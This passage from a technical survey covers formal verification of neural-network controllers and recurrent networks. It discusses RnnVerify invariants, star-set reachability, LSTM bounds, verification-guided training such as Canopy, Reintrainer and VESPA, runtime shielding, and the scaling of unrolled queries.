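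In a drone benchmark with 520,000 environment states, controllers with three nodes reached the goal with a verified probability of 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the original networks in simulation. The guarantee applies to the controller, so an engineer would have to deploy it instead of the network. Some tasks need more memory than a small controller has. On one benchmark where the controller had to handle thousands of variants of the environment, it fell further behind the network as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the limit on memory, the gap disappeared.

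## Speaker recognition and invariants for recurrent networks

Speaker recognition means identifying who is talking from a list of known people. Recurrent networks suit this task because they can process recordings of any length piece by piece. Their memory causes the same difficulty as a recurrent policy's, although they are not agents here, since their answers don't affect their next input. Jacoby and colleagues note that unrolling can take hundreds of copies of the network in real applications. Their tool, RnnVerify, needs only one copy for any number of steps because it replaces the history with bounds on the memory, and these bounds grow with time.

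### The snapshot network

The running example is the toy network from the previous section. It outputs a running total v(t) = ReLU(v(t−1) + x(t)), starting from 0. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps if every input x(t) lies between −3 and 3.

RnnVerify first removes the feedback. The memory v(t−1) becomes an ordinary input m, and the step number becomes another input t. The result is the *snapshot network*, which computes v = ReLU(m + x). Nothing in the network depends on t, which is there only so that constraints can refer to it. The query is

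$$\exists x,m,t.\;\; -3\le x\le 3\;\wedge\;1\le t\le 5\;\wedge\;m\le 3(t-1)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{ReLU}(m+x)\ge 16$$

The invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1) bounds the memory at each step. At step 5 the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15 and the answer is UNSAT. Five consecutive inputs of 3 produce exactly 15, so the bound is as tight as possible.

This answer also holds for the recurrent network. Suppose some sequence of inputs brought the output to 16 at step t. The input, memory and step number at that moment would satisfy every condition in the snapshot query, including the invariant, which holds at every step of every sequence. But UNSAT means that no values satisfy all these conditions, so no such sequence exists.

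A SAT result does not show that the network can violate the property. With the looser invariant m ≤ 4(t − 1), the query would allow a memory value of 16 at step 5 and return SAT, although no input sequence produces that value. RnnVerify also treats t as a real number, so the query includes impossible time steps such as t = 2.5. These can only add solutions, so an UNSAT result is still a valid proof.

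The argument depends on the invariant being true, which the same verifier can check by induction. At step 1 the memory is 0, and 3(1 − 1) is also 0, so the base case holds. For the induction step, the verifier searches for values with −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) but v > 3t. The sum m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so v cannot exceed 3t and the verifier returns UNSAT. Since v is the memory for step t + 1, the bound carries over to the next step.

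Each query contains one copy of the network, whether the sequence has five steps or 500. The method also works for conditions that change linearly with time, such as inputs between 4t and 5t, and for requirements about one particular step.

### Searching for the slopes

RnnVerify assumes a template, m ≤ α(t − 1), and finds the slope α by binary search, so the user does not have to supply the 3 in the invariant. The search raises α if the induction step fails, because the bound is too tight. It lowers α if the bound is a valid invariant but too loose, so that the snapshot query is still SAT.

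Starting from a range of −8 to 8, the search first tries α = 0, which fails because a single input of 3 takes the total above 0. It then tries 4, which is valid but allows a memory of 16 at step 5, then 2, which is too tight, and finally 3, which passes both checks. If the range becomes very narrow without success, the search stops. In that case, the property may be false, or it may need a more complicated invariant than a straight line.

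A linear bound can also be true and still fail the induction step. If the toy network doubled its memory at every step, inputs of 3 would give totals of 3, 9 and 21, all within the bound 7t. But a verifier that uses only the bound has to allow a memory of 7 at step 2, which gives a total of 2 · 7 + 3 = 17, above the limit of 14. No other slope α works either, because 2α + 3 is always greater than 2α.

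When each layer has one memory unit, RnnVerify goes through the layers in order and uses the bounds for earlier layers to prove those for later ones. In an example in the paper's appendix, a second layer adds up the outputs of the toy network, and the query is whether its total can reach 60 within five steps. The real maximum is 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45. Jacoby and colleagues propose the bound 9(t − 1) for the second memory and justify it by adding up all the steps.

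The bound is true, but if the weights are all 1, as their sums suggest, it would fail RnnVerify's check. At step 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first layer can add 12, for a total of 39, which is above the limit of 36. The smallest slope that passes at all five steps is 15, but it allows an output of 60 + 15 = 75 at step 5, which is too loose to rule out an output of 60.

### Units that depend on each other

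Units in the same layer are harder to bound because each one can feed into all the others at the next step. Here is a layer adapted from another of the paper's examples, with inputs between −3 and 3 and a sequence of three steps:

$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1+m_2-x),\qquad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-m_1+m_2+x)$$

Suppose the first guess is m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) and m₂ ≤ 0. The bound on m₁ passes, since 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on m₂ fails, because an input of 3 at the first step makes v₂ equal to 3. Raising the slope for m₂ to 3 fixes this but breaks the bound on m₁. At step 3, m₁ can be 16 and m₂ can now be 6, so v₁ can be 25, above the limit of 24.

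RnnVerify therefore looks for all the slopes in a layer together, with a mixed-integer linear program. For the upper bounds in this example, the constraints are

$$\alpha_1 t\ge \alpha_1(t-1)+\alpha_2(t-1)+3,\qquad \alpha_2 t\ge \alpha_2(t-1)+3\qquad\text{for } t=1,2,3$$

The program minimizes the sum of the slopes, which gives α₂ = 3 and α₁ = 9. It needs separate constraints for each step because α · t would otherwise be a product of two unknowns. The solver either returns valid slopes or proves that no bounds of this form exist. If the bounds are too loose for the snapshot query, RnnVerify adds constraints that require tighter bounds and solves the program again.

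The program grows with the length of the sequence, but it covers only one layer at a time, and solving it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. Longer sequences can also loosen the bound, even at the early steps. In the example above, α₁ has to be at least 3(t − 1) + 3 at every step t, so for 20 steps it is 60 instead of 9.

### 2,850 robustness queries

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to distinguish 20 speakers, using VCTK, a collection of recordings of English speakers. Each network receives 40 numbers at each step and has about 220 neurons, very few of which have memory. The first one or two layers are recurrent, with 2, 4 or 8 units each, and the next five are ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs.

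The experiments used 25 random inputs per network, holding each input constant throughout the sequence and varying the sequence length from 2 to 20 steps. The verifier had to decide whether changing each number in the input by at most 0.01 at every step could let the runner-up match or overtake the top-scoring speaker at the last step.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%, and left the other 931 inconclusive. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds, about an hour and a half. Checking invariants took 85% of the running time. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify proved robust at three of the lengths, and the total over all 19 lengths.

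| Units in the recurrent layers | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Total (of 475) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Almost half the proofs come from the two networks with two units per layer. For the network with eight units, RnnVerify proved all 25 inputs at two steps, five at three steps and two at every length after that. Interactions between units probably explain much of this, because each unit's bound has to allow for the worst case of all the others.

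The number of proofs falls as inputs get longer because the bounds keep rising while the real memory values usually level off. Consider the network v′ = ReLU(v/2 + x), where v is the memory and the input x is between 0.99 and 1.01. By step 20 the memory is between 1.98 and 2.02. The template's upper bound is a line that starts at 0 and must reach at least 1.01 after the first step, so its slope is at least 1.01. At step 20 it allows any memory value up to 19.19. A constant bound of 2.02 would pass the induction step and stay tight forever, but the template does not include constant bounds other than 0.

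Jacoby and colleagues also compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, on a seventh, smaller network that both tools could read. RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had no answer after 24 hours.

These queries are a narrow test of speaker recognition. Speech changes constantly, whereas each test input is a random point that stays the same over time apart from the small changes. Jacoby and colleagues chose the limit of 0.01 arbitrarily, and it applies to the 40 numbers that the network receives, not to the sound itself. A proof also does not show whether one of the other 18 speakers could score higher than the winner.

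### Counterexamples to some of the proofs

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, reran the benchmark and disputed some of the results. Jacoby and colleagues had reported that both RnnVerify and RNSVerify returned UNSAT for every query on the small network, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. When they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported that all 25 inputs were robust.

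Different queries may explain part of this. Jacoby and colleagues compare the winner only with the runner-up, while Tran and colleagues count any change of winner. In one of their counterexamples, speaker 10 overtakes speaker 1, and speaker 10 may not have been the runner-up. This would also explain why the results of RNSVerify, which encodes the network exactly, agreed with those of RnnVerify.

That explanation is less convincing for the result with changes of up to 1, which are 100 times larger. A mistake in the encoding seems more likely there, because contradictory assumptions make any query UNSAT. A quick test would be to remove the condition on the output and rerun the query, which should then return SAT. The 180-step result comes from the same small network, so until someone resolves this, it is good evidence that RnnVerify is fast but weak evidence that the network is robust.

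### Star sets

Tran and colleagues follow the memory forward one step at a time instead of fitting a line to it. They represent all possible memory states at each step as a *star set*, which consists of a center, directions, and linear constraints on how far a point can be from the center in those directions. To get the next set, they apply the network's weights to the current one and add the set of possible inputs. The constraints carry over, so the set retains relationships between units that separate bounds on each unit would lose.

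When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the exact version of the method splits the set in two, one for each phase. This version can produce every counterexample, and at 20 steps it was about ten times faster than RNSVerify. But the number of sets can grow exponentially. For one input, it rose from 3 at five steps to 4,181 at 20 steps, and the 20-step run took 378 seconds. The approximate version keeps a single set by enclosing the ReLU's graph in a triangle, so it can prove robustness but cannot refute it.

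On the four networks with more than two units in a layer, the approximate version proved 1,666 queries and RnnVerify proved 968, according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives 1,241 for RnnVerify. For the network with eight units, the approximate version produced proofs for 17 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps, compared with two for RnnVerify. For the network with two layers of two units, it produced only nine at that length, while RnnVerify reported proofs for all 25. The approximate version's inconclusive answers do not refute those proofs, but the problems with the small network are a reason to recheck them.

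Greater precision makes the running time depend on the number of steps again. For the network with two layers of four units, the approximate method took an average of 0.07 seconds at five steps, about 4 seconds at ten and 509 seconds at 20. On the same computer, RnnVerify took 2.6 seconds at 20 steps, but it proved the property for eight inputs, compared with 21 for the approximate method. Tran and colleagues' method can also skip most of the calculations that tighten the bounds, which reduced the time to 0.43 seconds and the number of proofs to 12.

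### Growing a polytope

An invariant can also retain relationships between units if it is a *polytope*, a region with flat faces, instead of a separate range for each unit. For example, a polytope can limit the difference between two units to at most 1. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, used polytope invariants in the same year as RnnVerify, for a network with seven recurrent units and 110 steps.

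The network performs a task modeled on a psychology experiment in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drifted mainly left or right. It receives a noisy signal for 50 steps and has another 50 to respond. One requirement was that the network choose the correct side if every sample of the signal is within a given range on that side.

To build an invariant, Zhang and colleagues start with a polytope of possible memory states and compute where one step of the network takes it. If the result is inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. Otherwise they move its faces outward until it contains the result, and repeat the check. If the polytope grows so large that it includes unsafe states, they advance the original polytope by an exact step and start over from there. Once found, the invariant covers any number of further steps, as long as the inputs stay in the same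 range.

This method settled 27 of 30 signal ranges within 100 minutes each, compared with 19 for exact star sets and 25 for an approximate version. On the three ranges it missed, the polytopes had about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps, while star sets needed only half a second. Star sets also did better on a harder requirement, in which one sample points the opposite way from the rest, settling 29 of 48 cases compared with 23 for the invariants.

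### LSTM and GRU units

RnnVerify and the star-set method of 2023 handle only simple recurrent units with ReLUs. Many practical networks use LSTM units, which control their memory with *gates*. An LSTM unit updates its memory c by

$$c' = f\,c + i\,g$$

The gates f and i, which are between 0 and 1, determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new value g to add. Since g is between −1 and 1, the size of c grows by at most 1 per step. An LSTM therefore always satisfies a linear invariant of the kind RnnVerify uses, with slopes of −1 and 1, but this invariant is usually very loose.

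In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Ryou, Chen and colleagues enclose curved functions, such as the products f c and i g, between flat planes. Their tool, Prover, fits a plane to sampled points, uses calculus to find where the function goes furthest beyond it, and shifts the plane to make it a valid bound. It keeps several candidate planes for each neuron and adjusts the mixture to suit the property being verified. They used Prover for the first study of certified speech classification. They also approximated the processing that turns sound into the network's inputs, a step that RnnVerify's queries leave out. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extended star sets to LSTM networks that classify audio.

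Long sequences were still difficult for gated units in 2026. Lin and Hong tested their splitting method on small LSTMs with sequences of up to seven steps. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes its linear bounds exact, but an LSTM's gates are smooth curves, so Lin and Hong choose the split that leaves the smallest gap between the curve and its linear bounds. For LSTMs with 16 units, splitting certified 32 of the 43 cases that simpler bounds had missed with two-step sequences, but only 8 of 50 with seven-step sequences. Each extra step adds four more gate approximations, so one split removes a smaller share of the total error. Lin and Hong left GRUs, a simpler kind of gated unit, to future work.

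Simple ReLU networks show the same decline over longer sequences. With 64 units, Lin and Hong's method certified 32 of 50 missed cases at eight steps and 12 of 50 at 32 steps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) takes another approach, bounding how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

### Recurrent networks in a feedback loop

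All these robustness tests assume that the permitted inputs do not depend on the network's earlier outputs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) addresses the feedback loops that agents create. It represents both the controller and its environment as recurrent ReLU networks and connects them, so that each output becomes the next input. As with RNSVerify's pendulum, any guarantee depends on how accurately the second network models the environment.

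Zhang and Xu's method tracks pairs, each consisting of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. From these pairs, it can compute which states the system can reach from a given region, or work backward from an unsafe region to find every start that leads there. The calculation is exact. They describe it as avoiding unrolling, but every ReLU with an uncertain phase at any step still adds a yes-or-no variable.

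To limit this growth, the user sets a maximum number of such variables. The method uses them for the ReLUs whose triangle approximations would have the largest areas and approximates the other ReLUs. In one example, Zhang and Xu applied this to a network with ten hidden units and computed the set of states it could reach at step 5. A higher maximum gave a smaller and more accurate set.

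## Using the verifier during training

When a finished policy fails verification, an engineer can train another one, but the new policy is no more likely to pass. Only two of the 780 Turtlebot policies passed every check. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, of hundreds of other navigation policies, nearly all did well in simulation but none was safe on every input. Researchers have therefore tried to use the verifier's results during training, or to contain the failures that remain afterwards.

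### Checking after every episode

Eliyahu and colleagues suggested running the verifier during training to check the policy against a list of requirements, and stopping once the policy meets them all. In their 2021 trials on Aurora and Pensieve, the requirements that the final policies met were already met early in training. Aurora never met two of its requirements, so this rule would never have stopped its training.

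The Aurora trial was short, but there was little reason to expect a change, because the verifier's results had no effect on the training and Aurora received the same reward whether or not it met a requirement.

More training can even make an agent worse at meeting a requirement. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found that as Orca, a learned congestion controller, trained for longer, it collected more reward but scored lower on how nearly it met a written requirement. They then made that score part of the reward and called the new system C3, later renamed *Canopy*.

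### Canopy: a graded score in the reward

Orca combines a neural network with the handwritten rule CUBIC. CUBIC proposes a congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once. At regular intervals the network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which changes the window W to

$$W = 2^{2a}\cdot W_{\mathrm{CUBIC}}$$

The network can therefore shrink CUBIC's window to a quarter or enlarge it up to four times.

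Orca had two weaknesses in tests. On one link with little delay, CUBIC proposed a window above 100, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50, much as Aurora slowed down on a clear link. On another, random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay made Orca leave much of the link unused. Yang, Saxena and colleagues wrote a requirement for each weakness and trained a separate controller for each:

- **Performance.** Queueing delay is on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the recent delays are at least 0.75, the window must not grow. If they are all at most 0.25, it must not shrink.
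- **Robustness.** A change of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier takes the full range of delays that the requirement covers, keeps the other inputs at their current values, and propagates the range through the network with interval arithmetic. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix M, a range with center c and half-width e becomes a range with center Mc and half-width |M|e, where |M| contains the absolute values of the weights. The final range contains every output the network could produce for these inputs, and usually also includes outputs it could not produce.

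The score is the share of this range that meets the requirement. Suppose the window must not shrink, and the verifier finds that it could change by −2 to +6 packets. Six of the eight units are acceptable, so the score is 0.75. If a later version of the network has a range of −1 to +7, the score rises to 0.875. A verifier that returned only pass or fail would have returned fail both times.

The score is 0 whenever the whole range is unacceptable, so a range from −9 to −1 scores the same as one from −3 to −1. The learner therefore gets no reward for improving until part of the range becomes acceptable.

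The new reward is a weighted average of Orca's original reward and the score:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\mathrm{Orca}} + \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{verifier}}$$

The main experiments used λ = 0.25. To get tighter bounds, the verifier split the range of delays into five parts during training and 50 during evaluation.

### What Canopy certifies, and what it costs

A Canopy certificate covers only one decision. It guarantees that the window would have changed in the permitted direction for any recent delays in the range, given the other measurements at that moment. Even certificates for many steps in a row therefore do not rule out a slow drift. Yang, Saxena and colleagues explain that checking requirements on sequences of decisions would need a model of how the network link responds, which Canopy does not have.

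Training also does not ensure that the verifier can certify every decision. The verifier fully certified the controller trained for performance at 50% to 66% of time steps for the high-delay part of the requirement, and at 62% to 71% for the low-delay part. These shares were 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. It fully certified the controller trained for robustness at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Some of the uncertified decisions probably met the requirement, since interval bounds are loose.

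The controllers also outperformed Orca in most tests, which used 18 artificial and four recorded patterns of link capacity. Their 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of measurements exceed, was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. With 5% noise, Orca lost up to 18% of its link utilization, while the robust controller lost at most 2%.

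On highly variable links with large buffers, however, Canopy used 7.5% less of the capacity than Orca, because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Training was also nearly five times slower, at 6.2 epochs per second instead of 29.6.

### Reinfier and Reintrainer: requirements over several steps

Reinfier, the tool that cast doubt on whiRL's results for Aurora, can check sequences of decisions. Yang, Zheng and Chen built it as part of a training system called Reintrainer. Users write their requirements in DRLP, a small language based on Python. A script for the toy agent, requiring that it never picks "high", could look like this:

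```
_a = [2, 4]
@Pre
[[0]]*k <= x <= [[10]]*k
[0] <= x[0] <= [a]
for i in range(0, k-1):
    Implies(y[i] < [0], [0.5] <= x[i+1] <= [1.5])
    Implies(y[i] >= [0], [5.5] <= x[i+1] <= [6.5])
@Exp
y < [[0]]*k
```

Here x and y hold the states and outputs at all k steps, numbered from 0. The lines after `@Pre` describe the possible runs, and the line after `@Exp` gives the expected behavior. Reinfier makes the k copies of the network automatically. For a liveness requirement, the user writes `orange` instead of `range` in a loop over the expected outputs. This joins the conditions with "or", so the requirement holds if at least one step meets its condition.

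The first line of the script produces two queries, one for starting states up to 2 and one for starting states up to 4. The requirement holds for the first and fails for the second, because the agent picks high from 3 upwards. Reinfier can search between 2 and 4 for the *breakpoint*, 3, where the answer changes. If the user wanted the requirement to hold for all starting states up to 4, the *gap* between the requirement and the agent's behavior would be 1. The gap should shrink as training improves the agent.

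Reintrainer alternates between training the policy, verifying it and working out how to adjust the reward. It penalizes a violation more when the state is deeper inside the region that the requirement covers. Suppose a requirement applies when some input is between 2 and 6, and the network is equally sensitive to that input at both ends. A violation at the midpoint, 4, has a depth of 1, while a violation at 2.5 has a depth of 0.25. When the requirement involves several inputs, those with more influence on the output get more weight. Reintrainer multiplies the depth by a factor that depends on the gap and adjusts the reward by the result. If the requirement spans several steps, the preceding steps also receive part of the penalty.

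Yang, Zheng and Chen argue that these adjustments leave the best possible policy unchanged, because they are approximately differences between the values of successive states, like the distance reward in the docking task. If they are right, and the policy with the highest original reward violates the requirement, that policy will also have the highest adjusted reward. In that case, the adjustments can help the learner find a safe policy sooner, but they cannot give that policy the highest reward. The guarantee comes entirely from the final check, since Reintrainer stops only when the verifier has proved every requirement and training has converged.

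The tests of Reintrainer covered six standard control tasks with one requirement each. In Mountain Car, for example, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and it must not accelerate to the left while moving fast to the right at the bottom. Reintrainer's policies met all six requirements. Policies from ordinary training met three, as did those from Trainify, a 2022 method that divides the states into cells and subdivides the cells where the verifier finds violations.

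Ordinary training was enough on three of the tasks, so they provide little evidence of the method's value, while the other three provide better evidence. Reintrainer also earned at least as much reward as ordinary training on every task, but the differences were small. On a pendulum task, Reintrainer averaged −133 and ordinary training −143, with a standard deviation between episodes of about 86 for both.

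To verify requirements over several steps, Reinfier needs a known, deterministic environment, or at least an over-approximation of one. Internet congestion control would be hard for it to handle, which is one reason the two systems are difficult to compare.

### Starting episodes at the counterexamples

Counterexamples can also determine where training episodes begin. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. Each action applies to a box-shaped region of states, so a verifier can follow boxes of reachable states from step to step without the difficulties that ReLUs cause.

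One task was CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When a box reaches an unsafe state, VESPA traces it back ten steps, to a point where the policy may still be able to recover. Half of the new training episodes start from such regions and the rest from ordinary starting states. Ordinary training might never visit these dangerous regions. For example, one tree with nearly the maximum reward failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

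To measure how much the counterexamples helped, König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starting states only.

| | Before | Same loop without counterexamples | VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| CartPole: mean reward (maximum 500) | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| Mountain Car: runs ending in a full proof | none | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

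Much of the improvement came from training further and keeping a new policy only if it did at least as well in verification. The counterexamples mainly made this faster. On CartPole, VESPA got as far in two rounds as the other loop did in ten. The verifier ran out of memory in most CartPole runs, so it proved no policy safe for the intended 200 steps. The Mountain Car proofs cover all 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

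The docking studies also trained on counterexamples, but they used states near a violation of the certificate's conditions. VESPA doesn't need a certificate, but its proofs hold only up to a fixed horizon and apply to trees rather than neural networks.

### Overriding the policy only where it can fail

An engineer can also leave a faulty policy unchanged and add a *shield*, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would break a requirement. A shield can guarantee safety even if the policy is unsafe, but checking every action takes time.

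*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured the computing time a shield adds in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task. Five of the best policies had no collisions in 100 trials each, yet the verifier found violations in all of them. A full shield prevented these violations but multiplied the computing time per episode by 31 to 40. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the checking was unnecessary.

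The study's method uses verification to find out where the shield can be switched off:

1. A sampling program divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that do not.
2. Marabou checks the regions that look safe. If it finds a counterexample in one, that region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into a smaller number of larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
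4. While the agent runs, the shield is active only when the current input is in an unsafe region.

In Particle World, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, which reduced the computing time by 41% to 65%. An episode still took 13 to 22 times as long to compute as without a shield. Marabou's checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster, but they have to run only once.

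The savings varied more for a robot navigating without a map. For three of the five policies, the shield was active less than 4% of the time, and for the other two it was active more than half the time. In this experiment, the researchers skipped Marabou to save time and relied on the sampling program. Safety is therefore probable but not guaranteed, because the shield stays off in any unsafe region that sampling misses.

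So far this method works only on finished policies. The researchers plan to use it during training as well.

### What the engineer has at the end

| | Canopy | Reintrainer | Verification-guided shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | certificates for some decisions | proof of every listed requirement, if training ends successfully | every action meets the requirement, if Marabou has checked the regions without a shield |
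| Steps per proof | one | one or more, depending on the requirement | one for the policy; the shield can enforce rules over time |
| Environment model | not needed | needed for more than one step | needed to build the shield |
| Extra work while running | none | none | region check at every step, shield in some regions |

Reintrainer produces the simplest result, an ordinary network with a proof, but it may never finish. Verification-guided shielding does not depend on the policy becoming safe, so it is attractive when retraining keeps failing. However, its guarantee covers only the policy and shield together, and is lost if someone removes the shield to save time. The shield may also choose a safe action that is bad for the task. Marzari and colleagues add that runtime shields have mostly been demonstrated in small environments with discrete states.

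Canopy has the weakest guarantee but was tested on the most realistic system, a modified Linux kernel sending data over emulated links. One bad decision by a congestion controller does little harm, so reducing their number may be more useful than proving something about a simplified model. Certificates at 60% of the steps would be of little use for a spacecraft, though.

### Meeting the requirement but missing its purpose

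A policy trained to meet a requirement may learn to satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. A window that never changes would satisfy both parts of Canopy's performance requirement, because it neither grows when delays are high nor shrinks when they are low. A controller that ignores delay would satisfy the robustness requirement.

The original reward discourages such solutions, so its weight matters. When Yang, Saxena and colleagues raised λ from 0.25 to 0.5, delays fell by 32% but utilization also fell by 8.2%. At 0.75, delays were 42% lower and utilization 10.1% lower than at 0.25. These results are consistent with the controller becoming too cautious to satisfy the requirement, but they could also reflect an ordinary trade-off, since a sender that keeps queues short will sometimes leave a link idle.

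VESPA's CartPole results are stronger evidence. The goal is to keep the pole up for as long as possible, and the reward counts up to 500 steps, but the requirement covers only the first 200. After the policies were trained with counterexamples, the verifier could prove safety for more steps, but the mean reward fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues think this is probably because their training episodes stopped at step 200, so the policies had no incentive to keep the pole up after that. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the loop without counterexamples had the same limit and its mean reward fell only to 477. The median after VESPA was still 492, so a minority of policies must have become much worse.

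On Mountain Car, the mean reward rose from 84 to 92. The requirement there was to reach the goal, which is nearly the same as the purpose of the task, so training to meet the requirement also improved performance.

An engineer could look for this problem by keeping some requirements out of training and checking them only at the end, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. For Canopy, a good requirement to hold out would be that the window eventually grows on a clear link, which a window that never changes would fail. But this requirement covers several steps, so checking it would require a different verifier and a model of the link.

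## How many steps can be proved

Marabou has solved unrolled queries with up to 12 copies of a policy, for the Turtlebot and the docking spacecraft. Real runs are usually much longer. Verifying a whole run requires either far more copies or an argument that extends the result of a short query to runs of any length.

| Case | ReLUs per copy | Copies | ReLUs in the query | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
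| Aurora, property 1 | 48 | 10 | 480 | seconds | bounded search |
| Aurora, property 4 | 48 | 8 | 384 | hours | bounded search |
| Aurora, property 4, k-induction | 48 | 5 | 240 | 4.5 hours | unbounded proof (disputed) |
| Pensieve, property 2 | 384 | 8 | about 3,072 | about an hour | bounded search |
| Pensieve, property 2, k-induction | 384 | 1 | 384 | about 11 seconds per query | unbounded proof under narrow conditions |
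| DeepRM, job 2 against waiting | 20 | 1 | 20 | seconds | unbounded proof |
| Turtlebot, full cycles | 32 | 12 | 384 | often hours, some over 12 | unbounded, for turning on the spot |
| Docking, k-induction | 40 | 1 to 12 | 40 to 480 | median under 2 seconds, longest 72 minutes | unbounded proof of progress, not of docking |
| Docking, certificate | 40 | 1 | about 160, including the certificate | 5.7 hours with training | unbounded proof |
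| Lunar lander with memory | 64 | 10 | about 640 | 7 to 9 minutes | bounded search |
| Speaker recognition | about 220 | 1 | about 220 | median 5 seconds | proof for up to 20 steps |

The times are only roughly comparable because the computers differed. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues used a single thread at 2.5 GHz, while Amir and colleagues used six cores at 3 GHz.

### The worst case and the measured times

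Since k copies of a network with n ReLUs contain kn ReLUs, the worst case is 2ᵏⁿ combinations of phases. For Aurora, each extra copy multiplies the number of combinations by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The queries for property 4 took only seconds even at k = 3, whereas a query that took one second at k = 1 would take about nine million years at k = 2 if the running time grew by the same factor.

The queries with the longest worst-case running times aren't always the slowest in practice. Pensieve's query at k = 8 has about eight times as many ReLUs as Aurora's query for property 4 at the same horizon, yet it finished in about an hour, while Aurora's took hours. Of the three queries in the table with exactly 384 ReLUs, one took about 11 seconds, one took hours, and many of the Turtlebot's had no answer after 12 hours.

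A better guide is the number of ReLU phases that the constraints do not fix, because the solver never has to split on the others. In the 11-second Pensieve query, only the number of remaining chunks varies, so most of the ReLUs probably have a fixed phase. Aurora's query for property 4 at k = 8 has about 24 unknowns, and eight of them are sending ratios that can take any value of 2 or more. The Turtlebot's query has 14 unknowns, but most are distances that can range from a safe gap to the limit of the scanner.

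Pensieve's longer query is large but heavily constrained. The buffer holds exactly four seconds in every state, one of the two linked histories has fixed values, and much of the history is still zero. These constraints probably fix most of the 3,072 phases before the solver has to split. Aurora's property 1 similarly confines every input to a very narrow range.

The bounds can also get looser from one copy to the next. Suppose the toy agent, which picks high when x is at least 3, could start anywhere between 0 and 4. Low leads to a state between 0.5 and 1.5, and high leads to one between 5.5 and 6.5. A verifier that keeps only the lowest and highest value of each state would put the second state and every later one between 0.5 and 6.5. With ten copies, all 20 ReLUs would seem undecided, which allows about a million combinations.

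Apart from the boundary case x = 3, only two of these combinations can occur, because the later actions are all low if the first is low and all high if it is high. A single split in the first copy therefore settles the other nine, while a split in the last copy settles only that one. This is why it often helps to split early in the run, as Lin and Hong do for recurrent networks, or to split the range of an intermediate state, as CLIPPER does.

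Aurora's queries don't have this problem, because its transition relation is so loose that no copy's output affects another copy's input. Their difficulty comes only from the wide input ranges.

### Cycle queries and induction queries

For Aurora's property 4 at k = 5, the cycle search took minutes, while the k-induction query took 4.5 hours on a faster computer. The k-induction query has 42 unknowns, and the cycle search has 15. In a cycle, the same few statistics fill every window, so a bound that the solver derives in one copy of the network also applies to the others.

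Some geometry shows how much the unknowns matter. Amir and colleagues describe Aurora's network as having a single hidden layer. Each ReLU then changes phase where a weighted sum of the unknowns is zero, which is a flat surface in the space of all the unknowns. N such surfaces divide a space with m dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{N}{i}$$

regions, and each region corresponds to one combination of phases. Because no copy's output affects another's input, the formula applies to all the copies together.

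| Query for property 4 | ReLUs (N) | Unknowns (m) | Worst case, 2ᴺ | Regions at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle search, 5 copies | 240 | 15 | 2²⁴⁰ | about 2⁷⁸ | minutes |
| Cycle search, 8 copies | 384 | 24 | 2³⁸⁴ | about 2¹²⁶ | hours |
| k-induction, 5 copies | 240 | 42 | 2²⁴⁰ | about 2¹⁵⁷ | 4.5 hours |

By this count, the k-induction query with five copies could be harder than the cycle search with eight, but these numbers are only upper limits. Property 1 at k = 10 has a limit of about 2¹¹⁷ regions, not far below the limit for the eight-copy search, but its narrow ranges exclude nearly all of those regions, and the query took seconds.

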